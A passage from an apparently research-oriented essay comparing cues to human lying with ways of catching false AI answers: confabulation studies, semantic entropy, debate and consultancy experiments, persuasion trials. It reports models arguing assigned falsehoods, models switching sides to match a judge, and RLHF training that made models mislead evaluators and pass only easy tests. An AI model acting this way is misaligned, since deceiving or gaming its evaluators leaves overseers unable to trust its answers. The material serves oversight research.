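Nobody can calculate the second difference, because there are no true reviews written by a model. Comparing ChatGPT's reviews with human lies doesn't help, because they also differ in all the ways ChatGPT's prose usually differs from a person's. Researchers could produce true model reviews by giving a model a real guest's notes, having it write them up as a review, and checking that it added nothing.

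Giorgi and colleagues found that their classifier had slightly more trouble separating ChatGPT's text from that of lying people than from that of truthful people. They suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whoever writes it. But the lying people and ChatGPT both wrote on request, from the same prompts, while the truthful guests had chosen to post on TripAdvisor, and that difference could explain the result just as well.

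These reviews are also doubtful examples of confabulation. Someone asked ChatGPT for a positive review and it wrote one, which is closer to writing fiction on request than to answering a question incorrectly. A hotel review may also contain accurate facts about the hotel alongside the invented stay.

*MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024), a larger collection, confirms the stylistic findings. It contains 10,000 real reviews from Booking.com and 10,000 written by GPT-4, in ten languages. GPT-4 usually used more adjectives and wrote less readable text. In English, its reviews averaged 54.6 for reading ease, compared with 66.3 for people's reviews (a higher score means easier reading). In German, however, its reviews had fewer adjectives than the real ones. Like the smaller collection, *MAiDE-up* contains no human lies and no truthful model reviews.

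Provenance cues like these can also weaken from one model to the next. In a side test by Giorgi and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews were closer to human writing on the estimated traits than the older ChatGPT's, although GPT-4's reviews were also much shorter. A judge who had learned to recognise the older model's style would have to learn new cues for the newer one.

### True and false text from the same model

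*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) included the missing group. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and the paper examined whether style reveals falsehood when a machine does the writing. The study used Grover, a language model trained on news that comes with a detector for machine-written articles.

Researchers gave the language model Grover a CNN article followed by a question about it, and took the next sentence it generated as its answer. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest by hand, counting an answer as false if it contained at least one false statement. They then removed the sentence containing the right answer from the article, so that the detector could not just check answers against it, and trained the detector on both true and false answers.

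The detector distinguished false answers from true ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from length, because false answers tended to be longer. A classifier using only length reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

Telling human text from machine text was much easier. When the true answers came from people and the false ones from Grover, accuracy rose to 83%. In another test, the trained detector spotted a single machine-written sentence at the end of a *New York Times* article 95% of the time. A study that took all its true text from people would have made the detector look far better at finding falsehoods than it was.

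Schuster and colleagues conclude that language models keep the same style whatever the underlying motive, whereas people write differently when they lie. But Grover, the model in their experiment, had no motive in either condition. It produced all its answers in the same way, and people sorted them afterwards, imagining that a malicious user would keep the false ones and a responsible user the true ones. The false answers were therefore close to confabulations, and the result suggests only that style does little to help a judge recognize confabulations. The experiment did not test a model that has the right answer and a reason to hide it.

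Even 62% is above chance, so wording does carry some information. Grover dates from 2019, and later chatbots have been trained on human ratings. That training might lead them to hedge when they are likely to be wrong, or to sound sure regardless, and either habit would change what a judge can learn from their wording. The probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested do not settle the matter, because a judge has only the text.

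Schuster and colleagues also tested inserted errors by deleting some uses of "not" or "no" from *New York Times* articles and adding the same number elsewhere, where a negation was plausible according to GPT-2. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article and 65% with six or ten. This is expected because a journalist wrote nearly every word and adding or removing a negation doesn't change the style.

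A volunteer who could consult outside sources identified falsehoods in Grover's answers better than one who had only the text. The volunteer with only the text judged about 100 answers and got an F1 score of 0.68, while the other got 0.84. F1 combines the share of falsehoods a judge catches with the share of her accusations that are right. Two people are too few to measure the size of the benefit, but a claim can be checked against a source regardless of who made it or what they knew.

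### Whether confabulations are rich in detail

The invented cases in the 2023 court brief suggest that confabulations can be detailed even if human lies are not. Anyone with a legal database could check those cases, and a human liar would avoid that kind of detail.

One of Grover's answers in the study by Schuster and colleagues looks similar. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, Grover should have named President Cristina Fernandez of Argentina. Instead it named one of her opponents and gave that opponent an elaborate official title. On the same article, Grover also produced a much vaguer true answer, that higher taxes had an impact on grain farmers.

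Two examples can't establish a general tendency, but Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) offer broader evidence on a slightly different property. In *Confabulation*, they analysed popular collections of model hallucinations and found that the hallucinated outputs were more story-like and more coherent than the accurate ones. A story-like answer need not contain many specific facts. "The villagers worked all winter and finally opened their bridge" tells more of a story than "The bridge opened on 4 May 1911", but has fewer checkable details. If the finding holds for other material, it still reverses one cue to human lying, because DePaulo and colleagues found that liars tell less compelling tales than truth-tellers.

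Model reviews of hotels, in contrast, can be bland. In *MAiDE-up*, an English guest praises the receptionists, "especially Mr. Omar", and another complains of mould in the bathroom and a smell of cigarettes. GPT-4's reviews mention helpful staff, clean rooms and a central location. They have more adjectives than the guests' reviews, but adjectives are a poor measure of specific detail. How much detail a model invents probably depends on the genre, because a legal citation, unlike a hotel review, needs a name, a court and a year.

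Length complicates any comparison. Suppose that each factual claim in a model's answers is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer that makes ten claims contains an error 40% of the time. Detailed answers would therefore count as false more often, even if the model were equally reliable about every detail. This may be part of why Grover's false answers were longer.

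A judge who had learned from human liars that detailed accounts tend to be true would give the most trust to the model answers most likely to contain an error. Judging each claim separately removes the effect of length and is the only way to find out whether false claims are more specific than true ones.

### The cues side by side

The table compares the findings on people with these studies' findings on false and true text from the same model. "Missing" means that none of these studies compared a model's false and true text on that cue.

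| Cue | Human lies compared with human truths | Model falsehoods compared with true model text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | Less | Missing for detail itself; Grover's false answers were longer, partly because of how researchers labelled them |
| Checkable detail | Less | Missing; invented court cases suggest a reversal |
| Story-like form and coherence | Less compelling stories | More, according to Sui and colleagues |
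| Emotion | More negative emotion on average; often exaggerated in fake reviews | Missing; ChatGPT's text is more emotional than people's |
| Reference to oneself | More distance on average; more first-person words in several sets of fake reviews | Missing |
| Words of perception | Fewer on average; more in one set of fake reviews | Missing |
| Words about thinking | Fewer on average; more in the fake reviews of Salminen and colleagues | Missing |
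| Expressed uncertainty | No more than in truthful accounts | Missing |
| Ordinary imperfections | Fewer | Missing |
| Style as a whole | AUROC of 0.678 in hotel reviews | 71% accuracy for Grover's answers, 62% for short ones |

Chatbots seldom stop to correct themselves or say that they have forgotten a name, whether or not the answer is right. A judge who has learned to distrust accounts without such imperfections would probably distrust nearly everything a model writes. Her false-alarm rate on true model answers would be as high as her hit rate on confabulations.

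If confabulations contain at least as many checkable details, such as names and dates, as true answers do, a judge who finds such details reassuring will accept false answers. The judge would do better to look up some of the details.

New evidence would be most useful on expressed uncertainty. Human liars know what they are hiding, so they have no particular reason to sound unsure. A model that is guessing could sound unsure if its training had taught it to put its uncertainty into words. When it doesn't, the uncertainty may still show when the question is repeated, because the model may guess differently.

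### Measuring how much the answers vary

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently in separate conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this variation to test for confabulations. Their definition of "confabulation" is narrower than the one based on knowledge. It covers only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they can change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose words.

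The procedure starts by asking the model the same question several times, each time without the earlier answers. Another model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1911" and "It opened in 1911" count as the same answer to a question about a bridge. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. (This is the version that counts answers. Another version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it.)

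Suppose that ten attempts at the bridge question produce four answers of 1911, three of 1913, two of 1908 and one of 1921. Then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1)

= 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats

If all ten answers agree, H = 0. If nine agree and one differs, H = 0.33. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the maximum for ten answers.

Grouping answers by meaning is essential because ten phrasings of the same correct date would otherwise look like ten different answers. The measure works best when a question has one right answer, since even a well-informed model could score high on a question with many, such as "Name a river in France."

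For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues first break the passage into separate claims. They then generate questions that each claim would answer and measure how much the answers to those questions vary. This can reveal one arbitrary date in an otherwise reliable biography.

A small number of attempts can miss variation in a model's answers. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten attempts will all agree with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An entropy of zero from ten answers is therefore weak evidence that the model would always give the same answer, and even a consistent answer may be wrong.

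### Consistent lies and confident errors

Entropy across repeated answers does not reliably separate confabulations from lies. High entropy is a sign of guessing, and many confabulations are guesses, but others have low entropy. Lies can also have high entropy, even though a liar has one story to tell. Suppose someone asks four models for the capital of Australia, ten times each, and gets only wrong answers.

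| What lies behind the answers | The ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right answer, and its prompt tells it to insist on Sydney | Sydney 10 times | 0 |
| The model has the right answer, and its prompt tells it only to lie | Sydney 4, Melbourne 3, Perth 2, Brisbane 1 | 1.28 |
| The model has no settled answer and guesses | Sydney 4, Melbourne 3, Perth 2, Brisbane 1 | 1.28 |
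| The model has learned from its training text that the capital is Sydney | Sydney 10 times | 0 |

The examples are invented, but they show that lies and errors can both produce either constant or varying answers. Entropy measures how much the answers vary, but determining why they vary requires other evidence.

Asking the question neutrally, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK, would separate most of these cases. Without the instruction to lie, the two lying models should name Canberra. The guessing model would keep guessing, and the model that has learned the wrong fact would still name Sydney. Comparing entropy across prompts is therefore more informative than measuring it under one prompt.

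In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) describe errors that even this comparison cannot distinguish from lies. They found that models can give false answers with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Nobody tells the model to lie, but like the consistent liar in the table, it gives a stable wrong answer in one context and can give the right answer in another. An experimenter who took low entropy plus latent knowledge as proof of a lie would mistake these errors for lies.

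A model can consistently give a false answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. Such errors are not confabulations, and without evidence of an attempt to mislead, their intent is undetermined. If they are common, a study that identifies confabulations by high entropy will leave them out, and its judges will not see the model's most consistent false answers.

### Why one transcript is not enough

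Detectives interview witnesses separately because people who invent their stories independently will probably contradict one another. Asking a model the same question in fresh conversations works similarly because each conversation has no access to the answers given in the others. The method fails when witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, and likewise when a model's prompt or training supplies the same falsehood every time.

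A judge who reads one transcript can't tell how consistently the model gives the same answer. If the answer is "1911", the sentence would be the same whether the model gave that answer ten times out of ten or only four. The judge could notice any hedging, but a fluent guess may contain none.

Asking the question again in the same conversation is a much weaker test, because the model has its earlier answer in its context and can repeat it. Asking about a detail the first answer left out, such as who built the bridge, may reveal more. If the new detail contradicted the first answer, that would be a cue within a single transcript, though a model can also invent details that are consistent with each other.

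A human debater who has chosen her story remembers it and has reason to stick to it, and nobody can erase her memory and interview her again. An experimenter can give judges several fresh answers from a model, or the entropy of those answers, but can't do the same for a human debater. A judge who trained only on human debaters would therefore never have practised using this evidence.

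## Judges facing human debaters and models told to argue a false answer

In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested people and GPT-4 as speakers under the same two protocols, with judges from the same pool. Every speaker had the full story and defended an answer assigned by the researchers, so the human and model speakers had roughly the same access to the truth. GPT-4 was less effective at deceiving judges than the people were. Later experiments with stronger models mostly suggest the opposite, so the 2023 figures apply only to earlier models.

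### The New York experiment

Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They completed 413 sessions on QuALITY stories between February and August 2023. Nobody judged two questions about the same story. The researchers paid judges by the hour, so the logarithmic scoring rule affected only their place on a leaderboard.

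GPT-4 received a long prompt containing the rules, two sample sessions by people, and the story. The prompt specified which answer to argue and included an instruction not to concede, but didn't indicate whether that answer was right.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (of 500 characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
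| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The two GPT-4 settings did not differ significantly from each other or from the human settings. Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for answering 50/50 and leaving at once.

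Judges probably could not have reached perfect accuracy. After each session the debaters rated whether the official answer was really correct. They called it fully arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. A few of the "liars" may therefore have believed what they were arguing.

One question shows how an opponent helps. It asks why the Russian agent Pashkov, in a spy story called *The Cool War*, sells small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and a genuine quotation supports it: Pashkov tells them that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". In the debate, the judge at first gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The other debater then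 showed that Pashkov had taken the Cubans' invoice and left it in a stolen car, and the judge ended at 99% for the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and used the same quotation. There was no opponent to bring up the invoice, and the judge chose wrongly.

The researchers tagged the causes of every wrong verdict that judges gave in the human debate and consultancy settings. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common cause in debate, found in 46% of errors, was that the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In a third of the debate errors, the judge ended the debate too soon, either after one round or right after changing their mind.

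### Detecting the lie or distrusting the speaker

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4 in the same role. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 was honest (74%) than when it was dishonest (87%).

These figures look different as hit rates and false-alarm rates. In consultancy, rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Judges of human consultants were right 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest and 74% overall, so if half the consultants were honest, they must have been right about 88% of the time with those. A standard measure of how well a judge separates the two kinds of answer, whatever her general level of suspicion, is

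d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A judge who cannot tell the answers apart has a d′ of 0.

| Consultant | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | about 12% | 1.4 | about 64% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 26% | 1.8 | about 44% |

Much of the gap between 60% and 87% arises because judges were more suspicious of GPT-4. They accepted most of what people told them but rejected most of what GPT-4 told them, including a quarter of its right answers. They separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better with GPT-4, but with only about 40 to 50 sessions per cell, the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between GPT-4's 87% and 74%. The gap between 60% and 87% is unlikely to be due to chance, and a judge who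 met only dishonest speakers would have done far better against the model than against people.

Michael and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-4's weakness as a liar. A judge who caught it in a clumsy falsehood, or got it to make a good case for the opposite answer, could be fairly sure it was defending the wrong side. An honest GPT-4 could never show as decisively that it was honest, so some doubt always remained. They add that training for helpfulness and honesty may have made GPT-4 a worse liar, and that a better prompt might have made it more skillful.

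Judges developed particular tactics against GPT-4. They asked it to summarize the whole story, because it sometimes gave away the right answer in the summary, or they asked it directly about the other answer. They also watched for quotations that had little to do with the claims beside them. About a quarter of the text GPT-4 quoted in consultancy was repetition, compared with 2% for people. Human consultants could reply that the story contained no evidence for the other side, or pretend to cooperate while withholding that evidence. Judges therefore asked them for longer versions of particular quotations, or laid out a story in which the other answer was true and waited for the consultant to attack it.

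Judges were not told who the speakers were until the end of each session, but they could evidently often recognise GPT-4, since they had separate tactics for it. Some of their extra suspicion may have come from believing that a model had written the text.

### Timing, controls and honest falsehoods

The researchers did not run the four settings over the same period. They developed the consultancy protocol only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, after the participants had judged many human debates and the group had changed. Judges may have been worse at consultancy partly because it was new to them. A statistical model that allowed for differences between judges still found human debate better than human consultancy, but the difference was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.0487). Judges also varied much more in their skill with GPT-4 as consultant than in any other setting, so the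 result for that setting might have changed with a different small group of judges.

People and models also differ in response time. Dishonest human debaters took longer to write, but releasing both speeches together hid this from judges. A consultant has no opponent, so a judge could in principle have noticed a long pause before a human consultant's reply, whereas GPT-4's writing time would not depend on honesty in the same way. If judges did use these pauses to detect lies, human liars would be even harder to catch without them.

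Honest debaters also made false statements. Some misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, believing this would help the right answer win. Under the original proposal for debate, a judge should always vote against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because their debaters were fallible, and asked judges only to estimate which answer the question's author had marked correct. Judges still usually turned strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes misled them, for instance when a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. An exposed falsehood from the honest side contributed to 8% of the wrong verdicts in debate, or about two sessions. The same habit could do more harm when judging ordinary model answers, which may combine a correct conclusion with a wrong detail.

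These results do not test whether judges can catch confabulations, because GPT-4 never chose its own answer. The 87% measures how often judges caught a 2023 model told to defend a wrong answer. Asking for a summary, for example, works when the model has understood the story and is arguing against it, but a model that had misunderstood the story would probably give a summary that fitted its mistake.

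### Stronger models and more persuasive arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran both protocols on the same kind of QuALITY question with models as the only speakers. Their best speaker was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, a method in which the model writes 16 versions of an argument and another model, which has not seen the story, picks the one most likely to convince a judge. Sessions lasted three rounds, with 150 words per argument for debaters and 300 for consultants. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

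The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. In the test phase, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions without learning whether they were right.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help from a speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

With a newer model and selected arguments, human judges made most of their consultancy errors when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, as they had with human consultants in New York. In both cases, they usually erred because they failed to get the key quotations out of the dishonest consultant. So the strange earlier result, that people found a dishonest model easier to judge than an honest one, did not reappear.

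Khan and colleagues also varied how many versions of its argument the consultant could choose from, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. As the number rose, consultants with the wrong answer gained more than consultants with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for true answers but poor at arguing for false ones, which left more room to improve the false arguments. If so, GPT-4 lied poorly in 2023 partly because little effort had gone into making it lie well.

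In debate, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the advantage of having the right answer grew with skill. Human judges did equally well at judging debates whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Even with these better debaters, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak case from the side with the right answer.

In the same work, a model judge with access to the whole story picked the right answer 92.5% of the time. A model of similar ability, told to defend the wrong answer with the story in its prompt, could therefore usually have identified that answer as wrong. Most of its false answers were probably assigned lies, although some could have been sincere misreadings.

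All the debating models had been trained on human ratings that favour honesty, and Khan and colleagues warn that debate might work less well with models inclined to deceive. The debates also depended on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and a judge who had never seen the real one would have no way of finding out. Users are in much the same position when a chatbot invents a court case, unless they look the case up.

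### Arguing against a measured belief

In QuALITY experiments, a competent debater nearly always disbelieves the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to isolate disbelief by using questions with no correct answer. One question is whether a personal trainer should exaggerate her certifications to a client, and another is whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

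They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times each for their position on 300 such questions, and then reworded the questions. They dropped any question on which a model's position changed with the wording, which left 145. The models then argued both for and against their own positions in debates and consultancies, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which side had made the better case.

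All four models won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, without being told which side matched the model's stated belief, it tended to prefer the arguments against that belief. It rated them as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Carro and colleagues take the win rates as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views seem to explain them at least as well. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues themselves infer that its leanings mattered a lot. Most language models would readily agree, for example, that a trainer should not invent certificates. If the judge had learned roughly the same values as the debaters, they would win more often with their own positions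 because the judge already agreed.

The ratings of single arguments may matter more for lie detection. People's lies tend to be less detailed and less compelling than their true accounts, but these models' arguments were rated higher on clarity and evidence when they argued against their stated views. Carro and colleagues mention that the effort of lying can lead people to give more elaborate accounts, but they doubt that this applies to models. A simpler possibility is that an unpopular position needs more argument. In either case, a judge who took clarity and evidence as signs of sincerity would tend to trust the wrong arguments. The evidence is limited because every judge was a model and the belief test measured only consistency.

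In one part of the experiment, the models chose which side to argue. They rarely departed from their own position when given no information about the judge, but they often switched sides to match the judge when a description suggested that the judge held the opposite view. A model can therefore argue against its stated belief without being told to, if the other side better serves its goal.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

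Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared human persuaders with a model on questions with checkable answers. Of the 1,242 people they recruited online, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some quiz takers worked alone, while the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version). For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned it for successful persuasion. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

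Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a person did. Those who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when people argued for wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did.

| Persuader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 64.6% | 14.9% | 1.4 | 60% |
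| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.3% | 11.4% | 1.3 | 68% |

Quiz takers were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones with either partner. They believed Claude more, which accounted for most of the harm when it was lying and helped slightly when it was not. New York judges had made the opposite error with GPT-4, trusting it less than human debaters. In both experiments, switching from a human to a model changed the judges' trust more clearly than their ability to tell right from wrong answers. The values of d′ are not comparable between the experiments because quiz takers could draw on general knowledge, which judges of an unfamiliar story could not do.

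A second study used DeepSeek v3 in place of Claude. On the question types both studies shared, when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek, compared with 28.2% with the human persuaders in the first study. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the difference was not significant. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one with Claude.

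Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. When it argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the tenth, enough to remove most of its lead. Human persuaders' success did not decline. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it became less willing to follow Claude afterwards (72.6% before and 60.5% after). The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. So people can learn to distrust a particular model within ten questions, at least if they know enough to recognize when it is wrong. Compliance fell mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that quiz takers did not just become suspicious of everything.

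Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, which usually covered one question, while people wrote 14. Claude also used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, and hedges such as "maybe" less often. In a statistical analysis, the words expressing extreme certainty accounted for part of Claude's advantage. Liu and colleagues are cautious about this result because such words may just accompany other features of a model's style.

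### Models against debate champions

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online participants, so a model could have beaten them and still been much less persuasive than a skilled debater. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on ten British policy questions. The debaters helped choose the questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

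Each listener rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift produced by people (points) | Models' additional shift (points) |
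|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more checkable claims afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant. In a further experiment, a model raised 14.7 pence more per £1 listener bonus for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had once raised funds for the charity.

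The model normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The coached debaters caught up only when Hackenburg and colleagues held the model to roughly human length and speed, which reduced its advantage to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted the speaker's persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

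The speakers in these conversations discussed policies rather than arguing for true or false answers, and nobody told them to lie. Both people and models still made some inaccurate claims, but listeners hardly noticed. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" correlated at only 0.05 with the share of claims that were wrong. No one established whether the speakers knew these claims were wrong, so they could be lies, honest mistakes or confabulations. The result suggests that people who are not actively checking claims miss all three kinds, but it doesn't show which is hardest to detect.

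Words of extreme certainty were not a consistent cue, since the models in this experiment used fewer of them than people did, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more than people did in the quiz. A judge who had learned from the quiz to distrust "completely" and "totally" would have grown more suspicious of the human debaters.

In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to take part in full-length competitive policy debates. They report that expert human coaches preferred its arguments and evidence to human-written ones. They did not measure whether a judge could tell when the system was wrong.

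### Whether people or models now make the harder test

In 2023, a skilled human liar was clearly harder to catch than GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was later harder to catch than human liars, though the people it was compared with were less skilled. By 2026, models changed people's opinions more than some of the best debaters in the world did. A human liar is therefore probably easier to catch than a model now, if both can write as much as they like.

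The case is weaker under rules like those in New York, where Michael and colleagues limited the length of every speech and GPT-4 wrote slightly less per round than human consultants did. Much of a current model's advantage seems to come from writing more, so such limits could bring people and models close to level. But the tie Hackenburg and colleagues found concerned opinions on policy, and none of these experiments set a 2026 model against an expert human liar on questions with a known answer.

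People and models may also fail to argue a false answer well for different reasons. Human debaters can run out of time or ideas, whereas a model trained to be honest may argue weakly or reveal the right answer. A weak performance from an instructed model can therefore be the result of a poor prompt, as it may have been with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues got more convincing falsehoods from a model by generating many arguments and keeping the best, and experimenters who want a harder test could do the same with a current model.

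## Judges facing mistakes that models make unprompted

An experimenter who assigns the false side of a question knows which answers are false before anyone judges them, but someone has to find the errors that models make on their own. That person may miss the same errors as the judges. Experiments on these errors therefore either use questions with known answers or count only the errors that somebody notices.

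### Accidental and deliberate flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed the same group of people both natural and deliberate errors. The errors were in summaries that each answered a question about one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. For each question, a model trained at OpenAI wrote one summary and a person wrote an honest one. The same person then wrote a third with a flaw meant to be hard to find. Labellers who hadn't seen the text before listed as many faults in the summaries as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms written by the model.

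Labellers found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they had the model's criticisms (each with a standard error of about 5 points). In the model's own summaries, they found at least one fault 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with the criticisms.

The two pairs of figures measure different things, so they don't show that natural errors are twice as easy to find as deliberate ones. The 27% is the hit rate for one particular flaw that definitely existed, and complaints about anything else didn't count. The 54% is the share of summaries that drew any complaint. Some of those summaries may have had no real flaw, others may have had several, and a complaint could concern a trivial omission. Some complaints were also wrong. When the people who had written the misleading summaries checked the criticisms of their own work, they accepted only 73%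 of those that labellers made alone and 71% of those made with help. The model's summaries had no human author who could do the same check.

The number of flaws matters a great deal. If a summary has k flaws and a labeller finds each one with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each summary has one flaw, a result of 54% means that q is 54%. If half the summaries have two flaws and half have three, labellers who find each flaw 27% of the time will still find at least one in 54% of summaries. With ten flaws per summary, q is under 8%. Natural flaws could therefore be twice as easy to find as the deliberate ones, equally hard or much harder. The figures for labellers with help don't show which is true, since a q of 45% with two or three flaws per summary gives 77%, close to the observed 78%.

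Even the misleading summaries contained accidental flaws. Their writers marked some of the labellers' criticisms as both valid and new, an average of 0.18 per summary from labellers working alone and 0.24 from those with help. But nobody knows how many accidental flaws the labellers missed. A fair comparison would need an expert to read each text in full and list every flaw with its severity, so that researchers could calculate hit rates for accidental and deliberate flaws in the same way.

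### Training a model on human approval

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such questions to test whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. They compared each model on two tasks before and after this training, and did not tell any model to mislead people.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the story, but it was usually too long to read in that time. In the programming task, a model wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a collection of coding problems with hidden tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the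 program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model produced each answer.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of QuALITY arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

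| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of QuALITY arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in accepted wrong answers as 24.1% and 18.3%, meaning percentage points. In both cases, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 60% more often than before. Wen and colleagues call these acceptances false positives, but for a judge whose job is to catch falsehoods, they are misses. In the first row of the table, the hit rate, or the share of wrong answers evaluators caught, fell from 59.0% to 34.9%.

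In the experiments with assigned lies, a change of speaker had mostly changed how much judges trusted the answers. Here they seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Let W be the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted, and R the share that were right and accepted. If the model is right as often as before, then

change in approvals = ΔW + ΔR

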